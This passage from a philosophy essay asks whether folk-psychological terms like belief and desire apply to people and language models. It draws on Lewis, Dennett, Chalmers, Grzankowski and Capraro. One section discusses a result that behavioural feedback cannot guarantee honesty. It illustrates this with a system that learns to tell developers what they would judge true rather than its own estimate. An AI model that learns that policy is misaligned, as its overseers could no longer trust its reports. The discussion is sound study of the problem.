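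A language model without such files is harder to place in the table. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations and dispositions to act, and reach a tentative conclusion.

### Belief as whatever plays the part

David Lewis thought that everyday platitudes about the mind define the words in them. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains this with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. We have never heard these names before, and we understand them only as names for whoever did these things. If we discover that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did them, we have to conclude that they are X, Y and Z. If the detective got one of the times slightly wrong, the names still apply, because the story is nearly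 true of those three. If the story isn't even nearly true of anyone, the names refer to no one.

Lewis treats folk psychology as a story of this kind, in which "belief" and "desire" take the place of the letters. Beliefs are whatever states have roughly the causes and effects that the platitudes describe. He expected scientists to find that these are brain states, but he allowed that in other creatures, other states might have those causes and effects.

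If nothing in people plays the part that the platitudes about belief describe, but the sentences in an agent's files do, then on Lewis's view the word "belief" could name something in the agents and nothing in us. The platitudes, unlike the story of the country house, are not about particular people. If nobody in the house had done the things in the story, and a theatre company had since hired three actors to do them, we wouldn't say that the actors were X, Y and Z, because the story was about Mr Body's death and they had nothing to do with it. The platitudes may not even be only about human beings, since Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, took seriously the idea that folk psychology might apply to space aliens.

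Lewis would probably have thought it unlikely that people completely fail to fit the story, and his rule about near misses makes that conclusion harder to reach. Suppose Anna's *a* plays the parts of both belief and desire. A knock causes it, as a knock causes a belief that someone is there. It sends her to the door, as that belief and a wish for company would. But when she learns that the knock was next door, she should lose the belief and keep the wish, and *a* can't both go and stay. So *a* fits only two of these three platitudes. Lewis would ask whether *a* deserves the names "well enough", and he admitted that there is no sharp line. For example, he thought it indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", an old term from chemistry, refers to oxygen or to nothing.

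Lewis was nevertheless confident that we have states that deserve names like "belief". He argued that people are capable of all sorts of bizarre behaviour, and that folk psychology correctly predicts they will seldom engage in it. He also thought that thousands of years of close observation had made folk psychology largely true. But if we predict people by simulation, we don't need a true theory to do it. Ben knows that Anna won't climb out of the window when somebody knocks because he wouldn't do it himself. Lewis could still point to cases in which being told what someone believes improves a prediction, since similarity alone doesn't explain them, but they are less evidence than he thought he had.

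### Belief as what best interprets behaviour

Interpretationists, including Dennett, say that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that can be explained or predicted well by attributing beliefs. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this criterion to people, apples and language models. Attributing beliefs and desires explains people's behavior very well and apples' behavior not at all. The paper argues that it also explains some of a language model's behavior, particularly its use of new names to refer to things. Anybody who thinks interpretationism might be true should therefore become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs.

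This position can hold even if we discover that our decision systems run on *a*, *b* and *c*, provided that talk of beliefs still explains our behaviour. But such talk may explain some systems' behaviour better than others'. If Anna goes to the door after a lonely week when nobody has knocked, we can interpret her as rational only by supposing that she thinks someone is there, which she denies, or that she went for another reason, for which there is no other evidence. We have no such difficulty interpreting the agent with the files. If enough human behaviour were like Anna's, interpretationists would have to call the agent a clearer case of a believer than people are.

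Lewis described the interpreter's task using an imaginary man called Karl. We know all the physical facts about Karl and have to "solve for the rest", meaning his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Donald Davidson set a harder version, in which we know only how the person behaves. Chalmers sees these projects as forerunners of his own proposal for AI, thought logging, in which a system records all of an AI's most relevant attitudes over time. Interpretation and thought logging both assume that the problem can be solved in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. If a thought logger attached to Anna had to enter a belief and a desire for each trip to the door, it would do so whether or not she had them. To discover that these were the wrong categories, we would have to check its entries against what she did next, for instance whether she acted as if she still wanted company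 after learning that the knock was next door.

More recently, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers has described language models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that it's raining if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it's raining. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that interpretationists define belief itself this way, whereas Chalmers is defining only the new word, which leaves open whether models have beliefs. Chalmers accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map may have quasi-beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers* argues that the term is useful because it lets us say, for example, that Claude seems to quasi-believe in the importance of animal welfare without ascribing human beliefs to it.

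The inward argument creates a difficulty for the term "quasi-belief", because Chalmers explains it by comparison with belief. If people had no beliefs, we could still interpret them as having some, so they would have quasi-beliefs, just as models do. Nobody would then have the real beliefs that quasi-beliefs were meant to contrast with.

The fact that we can interpret something in a certain way doesn't show that the interpretation is true. A seventeenth-century priest might have said that a woman with Tourette's syndrome was quasi-possessed, meaning only that he could interpret her behaviour as that of someone with a demon. He would have been right, but this wouldn't have helped anyone predict what she would do next. Quasi-belief is more useful, because Smolin and Wilder could use a single degree of belief to predict a capable model's decisions from its other answers. As long as such predictions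 succeed, we have a reason to keep using the word "belief" for models, even if it turns out that the word was never quite true of humans.

### Everyday talk as evidence

Many people who talk to chatbots describe them as thinking, wanting or knowing things. Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism, the view that this habit is some evidence about what the words mean, and so about whether models have such states. Other evidence can outweigh it, as when biologists say that kelp isn't a plant although people call it one. But the everyday use of "plant" still helps biologists decide which group to call plants, because it is a reason to reject a group so narrow that it leaves out most of what people had in mind.

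They apply this only to states that don't require much, which might include belief and desire but probably not consciousness. They claim that Fodor's account describes a state simpler than human belief, which they call F-belief, and that this state is real and mental. They don't claim that the account is the truth about human belief, which may also involve emotion and self-awareness. If a language model has F-beliefs, we may say that it has beliefs, as long as we make clear what we mean.

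They also say when they would give up this view. If a model's behaviour were never evidence of anything mental, attributing minds to models would be a thoroughgoing error, and it might be right to replace the everyday concept with scientific ones. But the arguments they examine against attributing minds to models concern how models fail on unfamiliar tasks and how developers train them. A discovery about people would challenge the view in a different way.

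F-belief allows that human belief may involve more than Fodor described, but on the inward argument it may involve less. If language agents had F-beliefs and we didn't, it would be less clear why we should call the agents' states mental, since they would no longer be a simple version of anything in us. Similarly, if botanists found that the group they had called "plants" contained plastic ferns but no oaks or grass, they would conclude that they had chosen the wrong group. Grzankowski and colleagues could reply that a state is mental because of what it does, just as a propeller is a means of flight whether or not any bird has one.

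They could instead look for a wider group that included Anna's *a* and the agent's sentences, such as all states that carry information and guide action. We could then still say, as we ordinarily do, that people and some machines have beliefs. But the group would also include many desires, so "Anna believes that someone is there" would no longer mean what people who said it thought it meant.

The arguments against sceptics also depend on confidence that people have beliefs. A sceptic may say that we don't need beliefs to explain a chatbot's answers, because matrix multiplication explains them. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that brain cells explain what people do in a similar sense, so the sceptic must either deny that people have beliefs or explain how chatbots differ. Most sceptics would find this choice awkward, but Churchland would deny that people or chatbots have beliefs.

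### New words for people and machines

Chalmers agrees with the Churchlands that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms, vague in much the way ordinary language is. He expects that researchers will have to refine them, which philosophers call conceptual engineering, and he proposes "generalised propositional attitudes" to cover states that don't fit the everyday words. One example is a mouse's internal map of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate although it isn't much like a sentence. A thermostat's reading and setting also count. This broader category lets us say that a system has a goal or a model of the world without first deciding whether it has a mind.

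Chalmers suggests "models", "goals" and "probabilities" as less loaded words for use with AI. This is a smaller change than eliminativists might want, because the words still separate how things are from how the system is to make them. They would describe the thermostat well but Anna badly. Chalmers allows that more precise categories might replace even these, and an account of Anna in terms of *a*, *b* and *c* would be an example.

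The distinction between expecting something and aiming at it is still useful for some systems. Chalmers points out that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough, because the same concepts occur in "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that expects a war may be useful, whereas one that aims at a war is dangerous. If a system has separate expectations and goals, any new vocabulary has to mark the difference. But for a system like the bank's model, the old question "Does it expect refusals or aim at them?" has no good answer, and an inspector who insisted on one would record something false.

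So the answer to whether we should give up the old words may differ for people and machines. If people lacked the structure and language agents had it, eliminativists would be right to want new words for people, but the old ones would suit the agents. A single new vocabulary for both would make most sense if people and AI systems lacked the structure in similar ways. Even then, people would need time to learn it, and employment tribunals would still have to decide why a manager dismissed someone.

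### What models learned from us about themselves

Sellars imagined Jones teaching people to describe themselves in terms of inner thoughts. Language models learned to talk about beliefs from billions of sentences by people who already did. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas describes these writers as agents who have beliefs and desires, form intentions from them, and write accordingly. A model that learns to predict text well may learn to infer these states from what someone has written so far, and then produce words that fit the beliefs and desires of a hypothetical author.

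If Anna and Ben are typical, Andreas is wrong about authors, but a model could still learn from what they write. People would have written as though they had beliefs and desires, and done so consistently, because they had all learned the same way of talking. A model that inferred an author's beliefs would be inferring what the author would say, which might be all it needed to predict the next word. If somebody later asked the model why it had recommended a flat, it might say that it believed the area was quiet and wanted to save the user money. It would have learned this form of explanation from people, along with whatever mistake it contains.

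Because models learn to talk about beliefs from human text, their statements about their own beliefs are very weak evidence in the dispute over folk psychology. A million conversations in which chatbots mention their beliefs are no more independent support for it than a million copies of the same newspaper are independent reports. A model trained on text without any talk of beliefs or desires would provide stronger evidence if it came up with these concepts by itself, but removing such talk would remove most of what people have written.

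Later training won't necessarily correct the mistake. After a model has learned from human text, developers shape what it says about its own mind, as Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) show in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. Developers often do this by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is guaranteed to make the system honest, even if the feedback is never wrong during training.

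Their example is a system that answers questions about weather reports. The reports give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so developers can check its answers about those, but nobody measures the sunshine. When somebody asks about sunshine, the system might give its own best estimate or whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both policies can earn the same rewards in training, so the rewards can't ensure that the system learns the honest one.

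Someone who sees only a model's answers can't check what it says about its inner states, just as they can't check what it says about the sunshine. The theorem allows the developers' feedback to be perfect, but a shared mistake about the mind would make that feedback wrong. Suppose a model with mixed states like Anna's accurately explained why it had acted. Evaluators who assumed that action comes from beliefs and desires would probably find the explanation evasive and mark it down. They would prefer "I thought someone was there and wanted to see who it was", so the model would learn to say that instead.

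A false description of a model can also become true if it affects what the model does. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling an AI to identify with different things, such as a persona or a whole family of models, can change how it acts as much as giving it different goals. Similarly, a model that learns to describe itself as having separate beliefs and desires may begin to act more like something that has them. For example, a model that writes "I want to save the user money, and this flat is cheaper" before it recommends a flat might come to depend on those two statements. We could test this by changing one of them and checking whether the recommendation changes. People may do the same when they talk themselves into a decision, but models are easier to change in this way because someone can rewrite their instructions between conversations.

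Models' descriptions of themselves could therefore be an inherited mistake, or could gradually produce the structure they describe. We can't tell which by asking the models, because their answers would be the same either way.

### People as language models

*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) is named for the reverse of the human template, the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. People used to take fluent speech as a sign of a mind. Now that machines speak fluently, Capraro thinks some people will infer from the similar speech that humans may also think like language models.

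Capraro suggests two ways the belief that human minds work like chatbots could spread. People may notice that a chatbot's sentences resemble their own and assume they share its other features. Words such as "prompt", "training data" and "hallucination" may also become ordinary ways of describing thought, just as "letting off steam" came from steam engines. Some comparisons are fair, because people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. The comparison becomes a bias when someone treats similar output as enough to show a similar mechanism, and ignores bodies, feelings, childhood and responsibility to others. Capraro has no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has, and presents the effects as hypotheses.

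The inference is invalid because two systems can give the same answers but work quite differently, as Barker's program and the small network could. An eliminativist would make this mistake by arguing that people have no beliefs because language models work without a list of beliefs.

Capraro worries that if we redescribe what people do as pattern completion, we may stop treating them as agents, and talk of inputs and outputs will replace questions about reasons and intentions. This may be bad in a court or a family, but that doesn't make the new description false. Replying that people obviously have intentions relies on the self-understanding that eliminativists dispute. The better reply is that nobody has shown that people work like language models, and there are many known differences, including how much text each needs to learn from.

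People also use language models to predict human behavior, as Smolin and Wilder did with social science experiments. Like Ben, a model could do this well without our knowing whether it was anything like the people it predicted. It might have learned what people tend to do from the huge number of descriptions in its training data.

Those descriptions are full of beliefs and desires. Someone who treats a chatbot as a model of his own mind and asks it how minds work will probably be told that people act on what they believe and want. He may think he discovered this by studying the machine, although people were already telling one another the same thing.
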